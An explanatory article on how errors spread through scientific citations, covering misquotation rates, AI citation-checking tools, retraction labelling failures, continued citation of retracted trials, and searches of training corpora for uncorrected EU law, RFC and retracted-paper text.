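Authors who repeated Hamblin's story had no German paper to look up, but many other authors may not have opened the papers they cite, even when they easily could have. In *Read before you cite!*, Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury used misprints in reference lists to estimate how often authors cite papers without reading them. One author who gives a wrong page number may have mistyped it, but when dozens give the same wrong number, most probably copied it from one another.

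Let T be the number of citations of a paper that contain a misprint, and D the number of different misprints among them. Somebody made each different misprint for the first time, which accounts for D citations. The other T − D repeated an existing misprint, so their authors copied the reference. Simkin and Roychowdhury gave the D authors the benefit of the doubt and counted them as readers of the original:

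share of citers who read the original ≈ D/T

One famous physics paper has been cited with a misprint 196 times, but there are only 45 different misprints. That makes 151 copied references, and the ratio of different misprints to misprinted citations is 45/196, or 23%.

The ratio needs a correction, because a misprint has more chances to spread when a paper has many citations. In their model, each new citer finds the reference in a paper that already cites the work, and then either looks up the original or copies what is there. Suppose that a share R look up the original, that the work has N citations, and that new misprints are rare. The expected ratio is then roughly

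D/T ≈ R / (1 − N^(−R))

If a fifth of citers look up the original, the simple ratio is 0.33 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.25 for one with 4,300. Simkin and Roychowdhury warn against comparing these ratios and wrongly concluding that the more famous paper had less careful readers.

The estimate also assumes that identical misprints come from copying. Two people can make the same slip independently, especially a common one such as swapping two digits, and a citation database can introduce an error. The estimate further assumes that authors whose references contain misprints copy as often as everyone else. That may be false, since an author who checks references against the original will remove copied misprints and drop out of the sample.

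Even a perfect estimate of copying would not show how many people had read the paper. A physicist may read an article closely, then copy the reference from a colleague's bibliography to avoid typing it out. Today a reference manager, a program that stores and formats references, can import the same faulty record for thousands of careful readers. An author can also copy a correct reference to a paper without ever opening it. The calculation measures where references come from, and it optimistically counts authors as having read the paper if they did not demonstrably copy the reference.

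A repeated misquotation is better evidence that an author relied on a later text, because someone with the original open would normally reproduce its wording. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of a passage that two sociologists had misquoted in three places. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and also quoted the passage, and six of them had copied the misquotation. *Theory of citing* also describes a study by Broadus that found a lower rate. Of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had misquoted, 34 (23%) repeated the book's mistake. *Theory of citing* suggests that many of the others had copied both references from some third text, which is possible but hard to check.

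### How often citations misrepresent their sources

To find errors of content, researchers compare citing sentences with the works they cite. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 such studies covering 32,074 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). They counted any claim attributed to a source as a quotation, even if it was paraphrased.

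About half of these were major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all (an estimated 8.0% of quotations). One author stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. In minor errors (7.8%), the source still broadly supports the claim. For example, one author wrote of 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations (5.3%), in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper. These three rates come from different sets of studies, so they do not add up to the total.

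Error rates vary widely around the average. By their calculation, a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some of this variation comes from differences between raters, although pairs of raters agreed fairly well in the studies that reported agreement. Some comes from what the researchers counted. Authors often cite the same reference several times, so a study that divides its errors by the number of references gets a higher rate than one that divides by the number of quotations.

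*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had put the total at 25.4%. The new figure is lower mainly because the counting method changed, not because medical authors became much more careful. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies with the new method, the rate fell to 17.0%, almost exactly the current one. They found no trend in the rate for quotations from 1984 to 2022.

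If each citation has an 8% chance of introducing a major error, and errors occur independently, a claim that passes through three citations has about a 22% chance of picking up at least one. The real chance could be higher for a claim that is easy to misread, or lower if an author along the chain checks the original.

### Checking with AI tools

Comparing every citation in a paper with its source takes days, so developers have begun to automate the work. Some tools, such as the one in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), check only that the cited work exists. Quotation errors are harder to detect, because the reference is real and the tool has to compare the meaning of both texts. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model's analysis of the text with the pattern of citations around each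 paper, and trains a program that needs less computing power to reproduce the result.

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that follows much the same steps as a human investigator. It matches each citing sentence to its reference and looks for the full text. If it finds the text, it selects the paragraphs closest in meaning to the citing sentence, and a small model judges whether they support or contradict that sentence. Only the unclear cases go to a larger and more expensive model, which answers several times. The tool takes the majority answer, or leaves the case to a person if the answers disagree too much.

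To test BibAgent, a language model wrote 6,350 false citing sentences about 254 recent papers, one from each of 254 fields, and experts checked the sentences. The papers were chosen so that none of the models tried could answer detailed questions about them from memory. BibAgent running on GPT-5 scored 98.8%, while GPT-5 given the whole paper at once scored 92.1%. BibAgent running on Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%.

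These scores overstate how well the tool would work in practice. Each system had three tries per sentence and succeeded if any try gave the right verdict with the right explanation. If the tries were independent, a user who runs the tool once with GPT-5 could expect a success rate between about 77% and 98.8%. All 6,350 sentences are also false, so the scores do not measure how often the tool would flag a correct citation. Even a low rate of false alarms would matter. Of 1,000 ordinary medical citations, about 80 should contain a major error. A tool that caught 78 of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce 46 false alarms, more than a third of all its warnings.

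When the source is behind a paywall, BibAgent uses what at least six other papers say about it, giving more weight to papers and journals with many citations. On the simpler false sentences, this raised GPT-5's score from 36.2% with an ordinary web search to 80.3%. But the method relies on most citers describing the source correctly. Applied to the Porter and Jick letter, it would probably approve the claim that addiction is rare in pain patients, because most of the 608 citations make that claim. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reproduce a shared misconception.

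The BibAgent paper itself contains a small error that a reader can find unaided. The text gives BibAgent's improvement with full texts as 5.7 to 19.8 percentage points, but the results table shows improvements from 2.1 to 25.9. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker for mistakes of this kind, which are source errors rather than quotation errors. One copy of GPT-5 looks for wrong formulas, calculations and contradictions within a paper, and a second removes false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 published AI papers for less than 50 cents each, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor.

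The researchers checked 316 of these flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Many of the false alarms came from faulty PDF conversion, such as a lost square root sign. To measure how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them and did better on formulas than on prose, so a paper that passes the check may still contain errors, especially in its text. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer mistakes.

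The abstract states that the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but the results section shows that this figure is the share of proposed fixes that were correct. The checker proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct, so it correctly fixed 65% of the mistakes. An author who read only the abstract would cite the higher figure.

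Bianchi and colleagues gave their checker no search tool, so it could not open the works that a paper cites. It still detected that one paper gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. The correct figure could only have come from the checker's training. A checker that relies on its training in this way could also accept a false figure that it learned from the literature, or flag the correct one as a mistake.

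## Finding retracted papers and those who still cite them

A citation can describe its source accurately and still pass on an error if a journal has since retracted the source. Anyone who traces a claim to a paper therefore has to check that paper for a retraction. The result depends partly on which database they use, because databases that list retracted papers often disagree.

### How news of a retraction should travel

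A retraction usually begins when a reader or another researcher complains, though sometimes the authors report the problem themselves. The editor asks the authors for an explanation and may ask their university to investigate. Meanwhile, the journal can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers that the paper may have problems. If the editor concludes that the findings are unreliable, the journal publishes a retraction notice.

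The US National Information Standards Organization (NISO) set out what publishers should do after a retraction in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). The publisher should put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title, with the colon to distinguish the label from an ordinary use of the word, as in a paper about retracted teeth. It should also watermark the PDF, link the paper and the retraction notice to each other, and make the notice free to read. The paper should normally stay online, with its text removed only in rare cases, such as a court order or a risk to somebody's privacy.

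Many readers never visit the publisher's site, so the news has to travel further:

journal page → Crossref record → databases such as PubMed and OpenAlex → reference manager → reader

Publishers register DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers, with Crossref. After a retraction, the publisher should record in Crossref which DOI the retraction notice applies to. The news site Retraction Watch keeps a separate database, whose curators read the notices and record the reasons for each retraction using a list of 111 codes. Crossref acquired this database in September 2023 and made it free to use. PubMed gives retracted papers and retraction notices different labels. OpenAlex, a free index of research that many other tools use, takes much of its information from Crossref. Reference managers such as Zotero compare the papers in an author's library with the Retraction Watch list and display a warning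 if they find a match.

The Retraction Watch database had 67,264 records in September 2026, according to Markowitz's *Retractions Revisited* (2026). *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) explains that these include expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements as well as retractions. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026) compared several public lists of retractions in August 2026 and counted 60,247 DOIs that Retraction Watch listed as retracted.

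### Where the news gets lost

The first failure can occur on the publisher's own site, where a retracted paper may not be labelled as retracted. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* examined 120 retracted papers and found that 115 were still available. Only 98 had a clear retraction label on at least one public version. A reader who downloads an unlabelled PDF has no reason to check whether the paper was retracted.

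Tesseract Academy compared the retractions that publishers had registered with Crossref against the Retraction Watch database. Of the 80,705 DOIs on at least one list, 72% were on both. Crossref's own records lacked 1,798 papers that Retraction Watch listed, and Retraction Watch lacked 20,458 that publishers had registered. An investigator therefore has to search both lists, even though Crossref distributes both.

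Small mistakes in a record can hide a retraction from software. The Crossref entry for one Elsevier paper gives its status as "retration", so a program that searches for "retraction" will miss it, even though the title begins with "RETRACTED". In about a quarter of Crossref's retraction entries, the publisher has registered the notice under the DOI of the paper it retracts, so nobody can cite or link to the notice separately.

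*Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch and two large citation databases, Scopus and Web of Science. It found 49,924 DOIs that at least one of the four marked as retracted. For 21% of these, another of the four lacked the mark. Scopus did not mark 32% of the retracted papers it covered, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science.

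Sebo and Sebo cite a more alarming figure from the same study, that only 3% of the papers were marked in all four databases. Most of the gap between 3% and the 79% without disagreement must come from coverage, because a database cannot mark a paper it does not hold. For somebody checking a reference list, it is more useful to know how often a database holds a paper but fails to mark it.

Databases also make the opposite mistake, labelling retraction notices as retracted papers. When Schneider and colleagues checked 201 of the supposedly retracted items by hand, 59 were retraction notices. According to Tesseract Academy, OpenAlex flags 94.5% of the notices it holds as retracted research, including the one with which *Nature* withdrew a famous claim about superconductivity in 2023. OpenAlex rarely misses a retracted paper, however. Of the 20,779 that Tesseract looked up, only 22 had no flag.

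An earlier fault in OpenAlex marked some papers as retracted when their journals had only corrected them. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, found that this happened because OpenAlex had reduced Crossref's different kinds of notice to a single field, retracted or not. One of the mislabelled papers was the 2020 paper that described a PCR test for the virus that causes COVID-19. OpenAlex repaired about 2,300 records in March 2024, but copies of its data from the preceding three months still have the wrong labels.

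Because of these false flags, a developer who cleaned a corpus by deleting everything that OpenAlex marks as retracted would also delete the notices, which explain what was wrong with the papers.

### How long the citations continue

In 2008 the journal *Chest* retracted a trial of omega-3 fatty acids in patients with lung disease because its data were falsified. Authors were still citing the trial as evidence 11 years later, according to the Illinois News Bureau's account of a 2020 study by Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Illinois, and her colleagues.

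*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) summarises that study's findings. Of 112 later citations, only five mentioned the retraction. Forty-four described the trial's methods or results, and these were the most likely to spread the false findings. The researchers took 35 of the papers that gave these descriptions and examined 161 further papers that cited them. Of those 161, 23 relied on information from the falsified trial without citing it.

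Hsiao and Schneider then looked at biomedicine as a whole. They searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed. They excluded citations from the year of the retraction, since those authors might have submitted their papers before the notice appeared. This left 13,252 passages from later years.

To find citations that acknowledged the retraction, they searched in or near each citation for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", and for references to the retraction notice. They read every match to discard phrases like "withdrawal symptoms". Only 722 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. This method would miss an author who called a paper "discredited" or "fraudulent", so the true share is probably a little higher.

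Most retracted papers have few later citations. In the same study, the median was two, and three quarters of the papers had six or fewer, but one had 844. In 2026 Gracia picked 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex. Other works had cited 212 of those 397 at least a year after the retraction.

It is less clear whether a retraction reduces citations at all. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study in which citations fell after retraction for 240 of 250 papers. But most papers are cited less as they age, so age alone could explain the fall unless the study compares them with similar unretracted papers. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports on such a comparison. Among a set of clinical trials, citations rose and fell in much the same way whether or not a journal had published a retraction or other warning.

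*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reaches a similar conclusion from weaker evidence, which is that the total number of citations kept growing after retraction. That total rises with every new citation, so it would have kept growing even if the retractions had sharply reduced new citations.

### Which later citations do harm

Citing a retracted paper does harm when the citing author uses a false finding as evidence or puts false data into a calculation. Other authors cite a retracted paper to explain what was wrong with it, or list it among earlier work without relying on it. A raw count does not distinguish these uses. Tesseract Academy counted 43,683 post-retraction citations to 391 heavily cited works and graded every one "severe".

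The two papers at the top of its list show why that grade is too harsh. The first, with 1,251 later citations, is PREDIMED, a trial of the Mediterranean diet. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 and simultaneously published a corrected version that reached much the same conclusion, so an author who cites the original may only be using an outdated reference. The second, with 1,171, is Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that most of its recent citers documented the retraction.

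How often authors acknowledge a retraction depends heavily on how well known it is. These figures come from the Wakefield study and from Hsiao and Schneider, who also collected earlier results.

| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share that acknowledged the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified omega-3 trial | 112 | 4.5% |
| Retracted papers in PubMed | 13,252 passages | 5.4% |
| Two COVID-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
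| Wakefield's paper, 2011 to 2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

Researchers can go on relying on a less famous fraudulent paper almost unchallenged, even after its retraction. *Post retraction citations in context* examined later citations of a paper on "authentic leadership" that a management journal retracted in 2014 for falsified results. All 23 citations, from 2015 and 2016, used the retracted paper's findings as support.

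A citation's position in a paper gives a rough idea of how much depends on it. In PubMed, only about 5% of the later passages were in methods sections, where authors describe what they used. Most citing papers mentioned the retracted work just once, often in the introduction or discussion. A single mention can still do damage, and the claim that opioids rarely cause addiction spread largely through such mentions.

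The reason for the retraction matters too. A journal may retract a paper with correct findings because its authors published it twice or listed somebody as an author without permission. Citing those findings spreads no falsehood, but a duplicate can still distort a calculation that combines several studies, because the same patients are counted twice.

Journals give fraud as the reason for a minority of retractions. Markowitz had two language models classify 16,663 retraction notices, with a third to settle disagreements, and they identified 1,540 (9%) as fraud. The other notices included honest errors, which can mislead readers just as much. The true share of fraud is probably higher, because notices can be vague. NISO points out that a publisher may need a university's consent before mentioning misconduct. A paper whose notice cites only compromised peer review may also contain made-up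 data.

### Retracted trials in medical reviews

Reliance is easiest to measure in a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of several studies into one estimate. A researcher can remove a retracted trial and recalculate the estimate. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in the VITALITY project, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They started with 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 systematic reviews (reviews that try to gather all the studies on a question) that had included those trials in a meta-analysis.

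They reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews, then recalculated them without the retracted trials. The percentages below take into account that one trial or review can affect many results.

| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
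| Either of these | 20.6% (18.5% to 22.8%) |
| Both of these | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

About four in five results therefore kept both their direction and significance. Meta-analyses of only a few studies changed most often. In the typical meta-analysis, one trial in six was retracted, but in 5% of them every trial was, so removing the retracted trials left no evidence.

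One review compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery. Across 19 trials, patients given droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick than those given granisetron. Sixteen of those trials were later retracted, and the remaining three showed no clear difference between the drugs.

Removing a sound trial from a small meta-analysis can also change the result, because less evidence remains, so these percentages do not measure how much false data the trials contained. Consistent with this, removal changed the direction of the effect in 8.5% of meta-analyses when the retraction involved a problem with the data and in 8.0% when it did not. A better estimate of the harm would compare each removal with the removal of a sound trial of the same size.

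Xu and colleagues write that a retracted trial contaminates about three systematic reviews on average. They got this figure by dividing the 847 reviews by the 312 trials that entered at least one of them. The average across all 1,330 retracted trials is about 0.6. They also found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that drew on the 68 most seriously affected reviews. A guideline can cite a review without basing a recommendation on the retracted trials in it. The anaesthetists' guideline, for example, cited the nausea review but did not use the comparison of droperidol with granisetron.

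In 38% of the reviews, at least one of the trials had already been retracted when the review appeared. Some of those authors may have finished their work before the notice came out, but many could have found it. The other 62% used trials that were retracted only later. CRESS, a French research centre, describes a study of 50 affected reviews in the top general medical journals, where this share was higher, at 74%. Checking references more carefully would not have caught these later retractions, so somebody has to go back and correct the reviews.

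### What has been tried

Most of the labelling failures would disappear if every publisher followed the NISO recommendations, but these are voluntary. They also do not provide a standard list of reasons for retraction. They exclude corrigenda and errata, so a journal could follow them in full and still leave readers unaware that it had corrected a drug's dose from 60 to 40 milligrams.

Checking for retracted papers has become cheaper because the Retraction Watch database is now free for any developer to use. Before Crossref acquired it, companies needed a licence to build the data into their products, as Science Editor (2024) explains. The Publication Plan (2023), a news site about medical publishing, lists EndNote and Zotero among the reference managers that flag retracted papers. The warning is well timed because it appears while the author is choosing what to cite, but it does not reach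 an author who copies a reference from another paper by hand.

A similar tool, RetractionBot, looks for retracted papers cited in Wikipedia articles and adds a warning next to each citation. It doesn't change the sentence that relied on the paper, so an editor still has to decide whether to remove that sentence.

Two randomised trials tested whether direct alerts work. The larger one, *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article* by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, divided 15,921 retracted papers into two groups. In early 2024, an automated system called RetractoBot sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in one of the groups. Over a year of follow-up, the papers in that group received new citations at almost the same rate as the others.

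This result may understate what warnings can do, because RetractoBot wrote to people who had already cited a paper, and new citations can come from anyone. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 81% said they had not known about any of the retractions. This suggests that ignorance is a large part of the problem, although the authors who replied may not be typical and some had cited the paper before its retraction. Warning authors while they are writing a paper that cites retracted work might be more effective, but nobody has yet tested that in a randomised trial on this scale.

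In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues identified 88 reviews and guidelines that had cited retracted trials on osteoporosis and neurology. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45. To prompt corrections, they emailed authors about 86 of the publications, and in some cases also emailed the journal's editor. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62% but did not lead to more corrections. A year later, only nine publications had been corrected.

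Avenell and colleagues concluded that journals should mark publications that cite retracted papers until their authors have dealt with the problem. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, already adds a warning to those that cite retracted papers and asks the authors to revise them. Readers can then see the problem even if the authors never reply.

### Checking a reference list

An author or editor can check a list of references in five steps:

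1. Find the DOI of every reference, searching by title where the list does not give one.
2. Look up each DOI in both Crossref and the Retraction Watch database, and in PubMed if the paper is medical.
3. Open the notice for every match. Confirm that it retracts the cited paper and does not merely correct it, and write down the date and the reason.
4. Read the sentence that cites the paper. If the argument depends on a retracted finding, remove the claim or find other evidence. If the paper is there for historical reasons, tell the reader about the retraction.
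5. Repeat the search just before publication.

A DOI search can't find a retracted paper whose record lacks a DOI. Hauschke and Nazarovets found that about 700 of the 47,720 records that OpenAlex marked as retracted in March 2024 had none. A title search can find these papers, but it may miss them if the title is misprinted or translated.

A preprint usually has its own DOI, so a search for that DOI may miss a journal's retraction of the published version. NISO asks publishers to inform preprint servers of retractions where they can, but acknowledges that a publisher may not know where other copies are. The investigator should look for a journal version of every preprint on the list and check that version too.

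Late notices are harder to deal with. Among the trials in VITALITY, the median time from publication to retraction was 21 months. A check made one year after each trial appeared would have missed about three quarters of the retractions, and about a quarter took more than seven years. Hsiao and Schneider found one paper published in 1975 and retracted in 2020.

The check also covers only the papers on the list. A review that has not itself been retracted may still include a retracted trial in its calculations, so for an important claim the investigator has to check the review's references too. Even that would not have revealed the problem in every paper that relied on the falsified omega-3 trial, because an author can take a trial's result from another paper that describes it without a warning.

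## Searching a training corpus for errors already corrected

The scientific part of a training corpus can have a hundred million documents, far too many for anyone to read in search of mistakes. It is more practical to search the corpus for uncorrected versions of statements that an official body has already corrected. In October 2026 Gracia did this for European Union law, Internet standards and retracted papers, then asked five models about some of the corrected passages.

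### From an official correction to a search

EU corrigenda suit this method because they give both versions of a passage. The French text of Directive 2002/15/EC required certain records to be kept for "at least one year", and a corrigendum changed this to "at least two years". An investigator searches for each version together with enough of the surrounding sentence to identify the directive, since "at least one year" must appear in thousands of other documents. If the search finds only the first version, the corpus contains the error without its correction.

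Gracia collected 5,673 corrections from corrigenda that changed a single language version (French, Italian or English). The first search used the 3,847 that applied to acts published by the end of 2021. The dataset contained the acts for 2,960 of these, but the search could distinguish the erroneous text from the corrected text for only 2,082. The two are hard to distinguish when, for example, a correction only adds words to the end of a passage, because the corrected text still contains all of the erroneous text.

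Somebody then has to read a sample of the matches, because a search can return the wrong passage or a page that quotes the old wording to explain the correction. Gracia set a standard for these checks in advance, usually at least 27 correct out of 30 randomly chosen cases. Six checks failed, and the paper reports each failure and Gracia's response. Gracia also wrote a plan for every step and recorded the plan's digital fingerprint in the Bitcoin blockchain, which proves that the plan existed by a certain time. For three steps, that time was 5 to 22 minutes after the first results.

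Anyone repeating the study should have people read the matches. In Gracia's study one AI model, Claude, did all the reading and judging, and separate sessions of the same model checked the results. A mistake that Claude makes consistently would pass that check. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review how serious the errors were, but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead, and both saw Claude's classifications. The only human reviewer was a law student, who looked at the published legal examples, six model answers and three sentences of the discussion.

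Gracia also has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measurement tool used in the study and markets itself as a way to manage business knowledge. The data and scripts are public, so researchers without that interest can test the results.

### What the searches found

| Dataset | Corrections or papers searched | Found in uncorrected form | Result of checks |
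|---|---|---|---|
| EurlexResources, a collection of EU law | 2,082 corrections | 1,989 (95.5%) | Failed with 24 of 30 correct; 30 of 30 after a change to the search rule |
| FineWeb-2, web pages in French and Italian | 1,764 corrections | At least 124 (7.0%) | About 116 after a further check |
| A sample of FineWeb, English web pages | 2,321 errata to Internet standards | 60 (2.6%) | Only 2 under a stricter rule about dates |
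| peS2o, scientific papers | 38,422 retracted papers | About 12,200 (32%) | Failed with 25 of 30 correct; 145 of 150 in a new sample |

EurlexResources holds acts as the EU first published them and apparently no corrigenda, so nearly every error was bound to remain. The 95.5% for EU law therefore reflects the compilers' use of the original texts instead of the consolidated versions, which include the corrections. It is not an estimate of how often errors survive in corpora generally.

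Many of the surviving errors are trivial. In a random sample of 100, Claude judged that 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the cases a provision covers. The last category was the most debatable, and without it only 20 remained. One Italian text applied a rule to companies with an average of 500 employees, while the corrected version applies it to those with more than 500. Another made the European Commission responsible for records that a different authority should keep.

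The web results are minimum counts because Claude read at most five candidate pages for each correction and stopped at the first that contained the error. Gracia used this census after an earlier attempt to measure how widely the errors circulate in FineWeb-2 failed its check twice. Of the 124 confirmed copies, 113 were not on EU websites, so the EU cannot correct them.

Internet standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs, whose publisher lists verified errors separately. One RFC gives the number of a setting as 51 instead of 53, so a programmer who copies it would use the wrong setting. Gracia counted a copy of an error only if the crawler had collected the page more than a month after somebody reported the error. The page could be much older than the report, so the matches are evidence that old copies persist, but not that people are still making new ones. A stricter rule used the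 date the publisher last updated its record of the error. It removed almost all the matches, mainly because the publisher updated many records in 2019 when it moved them to a new system.

The FineWeb sample was about 1/150 of the full English collection, so the full collection probably contains more of these errors. Multiplying 60 by 150 would greatly overstate their number, because many of the additional pages would repeat the same errors.

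The peS2o result is probably the most useful, because developers have trained models on this collection. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists it among the sources for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the team that made Olmo 3. Gracia searched by title and year, only for papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The search found 12,651 matches, and the check of 150 suggested that about 97% were correct, which gives the estimate of 12,200. The corpus contained nearly half of the retracted health and biology papers that Gracia searched for.

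In a sample of 145 correct matches, 115 (79%) had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus. That suggests the corpus contains about 9,700 retracted papers without a warning. Not all of them contain false findings. The stated reasons for retraction included plagiarism for 11% of the matched papers, duplicate publication for 10%, and errors or unreliable results for 27%.

### Errors made or hidden during text extraction

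Gracia also tried to count the papers in peS2o that cite retracted work, but couldn't because the corpus has almost no reference lists. Only 3 of the 3,001 papers checked had one. An investigator can find a claim in such a corpus but can't follow its citation chain. Gracia therefore used the OpenAlex index for the sample described earlier, in which 53% of retracted papers had later citations. The sample had 2,210 such citations, but 637 were to a single paper, and the median paper had one.

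Other errors arise when software converts a page to plain text. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) explains that a PDF file stores characters and their positions on the page, but usually not the order people would read them in. The software has to work out that order, and a mistake can merge two columns, as probably happened with the 1950s articles on bacteria.

The Olmo 3 team read its scientific PDFs with olmOCR, which uses a model to transcribe an image of each page. This can cause a different kind of error. Models given only the image tended to complete unfinished sentences or invent text where the image was unclear. These additions are harder to notice than merged columns because they read smoothly. To reduce them, olmOCR also gives the model any text and position data stored in the PDF. Old scans often have no stored text, and some have a faulty text layer from earlier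 software, which could pass an old error to the new model.

*olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) reports how an improved version of olmOCR did on small tests, such as whether one sentence correctly follows another. It passed 83.7% of the tests for multi-column pages and 47.7% of those for old scans, compared with 67.6% and 38.6% for the first release, the generation used for Olmo 3. These figures suggest which kinds of page to check first, but they do not measure the share of a corpus that is garbled, because the test pages are not a random sample of scientific papers. *Falcon Perception* (2026) reports that newspapers are also difficult because their columns interleave and headlines can change the reading order partway down a page.

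The olmOCR tests reward software for leaving out headers and footers, even though these can include a correction banner or a retraction label. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) includes the instructions its developers gave a model for cleaning scientific text. They tell the model to delete timestamps, version numbers and revision history. The model would probably delete a line stating that the authors had corrected an article in March, leaving no sign of which version the corpus contains.

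A corpus can contain several versions of a text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) examined RedPajama, an open corpus that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles found in it were versions from before 2023, because ordinary web crawls had collected old copies from other sites. Software that removes duplicates had missed many of these, often because they differed by small edits. An investigator who finds the corrected version in a corpus therefore still has to search for the old one.

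### Tools for searching open corpora

Ordinary software cannot quickly search several terabytes of text, even after an open corpus has been downloaded. *Infini-gram* (2024) solved this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other in the list. The program finds them by repeatedly halving the section it has to search, much like looking up a word in a dictionary, and counts them from the length of the matching stretch.

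The infini-gram website can search RedPajama, several other open corpora, and the complete training data of some OLMo 2 models, which contains about 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). infini-gram's *API Endpoint* describes how to search for two phrases that occur near each other, such as the name of the invented blood pressure drug and "60 mg". An investigator would also have to search for "60mg" and "60 milligrams". A result of zero is not always reliable, because the tool checks only a random subset of documents when one of the two phrases is very common.

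A suffix array is several times the size of the text it covers. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, a 2025 blog post by infini-gram's developer, estimates that storing one for all of Common Crawl would cost $560,000 a month. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a compressed index that is less than half the size of the text, although searches take seconds instead of milliseconds. Its *API Endpoint* page lists seven Common Crawl collections from January to July 2025 that anyone can search.

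These tools could help trace the unresolved origin of "vegetative electron microscopy". C4, one of the corpora that infini-gram covers, comes from a single Common Crawl collection made in April 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3. If the phrase is in C4, the surrounding text should show whether it came from the 1950s scans or the Iranian papers. A match would not prove that GPT-3 learned the phrase from that document, and the phrase could be in other crawls even if it is missing from C4.

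Exact searches miss errors that somebody has reworded. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also finds passages with similar, missing or added words. In nearly all of the paper's tests, it searched 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. But the tool treats "gold medal" and "bronze medals" as fairly similar, and it could do the same with "one year" and "two years", even when that is the only difference between an error and its correction. It is a good way to collect candidates, but a reader still has to separate the erroneous passages from the corrected ones.

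An investigator who starts with a model's answer can use OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It keeps those with the most unusual wording, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the question and answer. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds.

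The match may be about something else. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) describes an answer about Celine Dion's charity work that matches a sentence about someone else's. Even a relevant match doesn't show that the model learned the statement from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. OLMoTrace can also miss the true source when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which some names had been replaced. Each new name broke up the matching text, and for passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the original first.

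### What models answered about corrected passages

Finding an error in a corpus does not establish that a model has learned it. Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious corrections to EU law, each with one answer under the published text and another under the corrected text, and asked five models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba to answer them without any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 matched neither version, and only one answer was some form of "I don't know."

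Of the 127 answers that matched one version, 57 (45%) matched the erroneous one. The likely range is wide, 31% to 60%, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. The rate was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for other corrections, and it did not clearly depend on model size.

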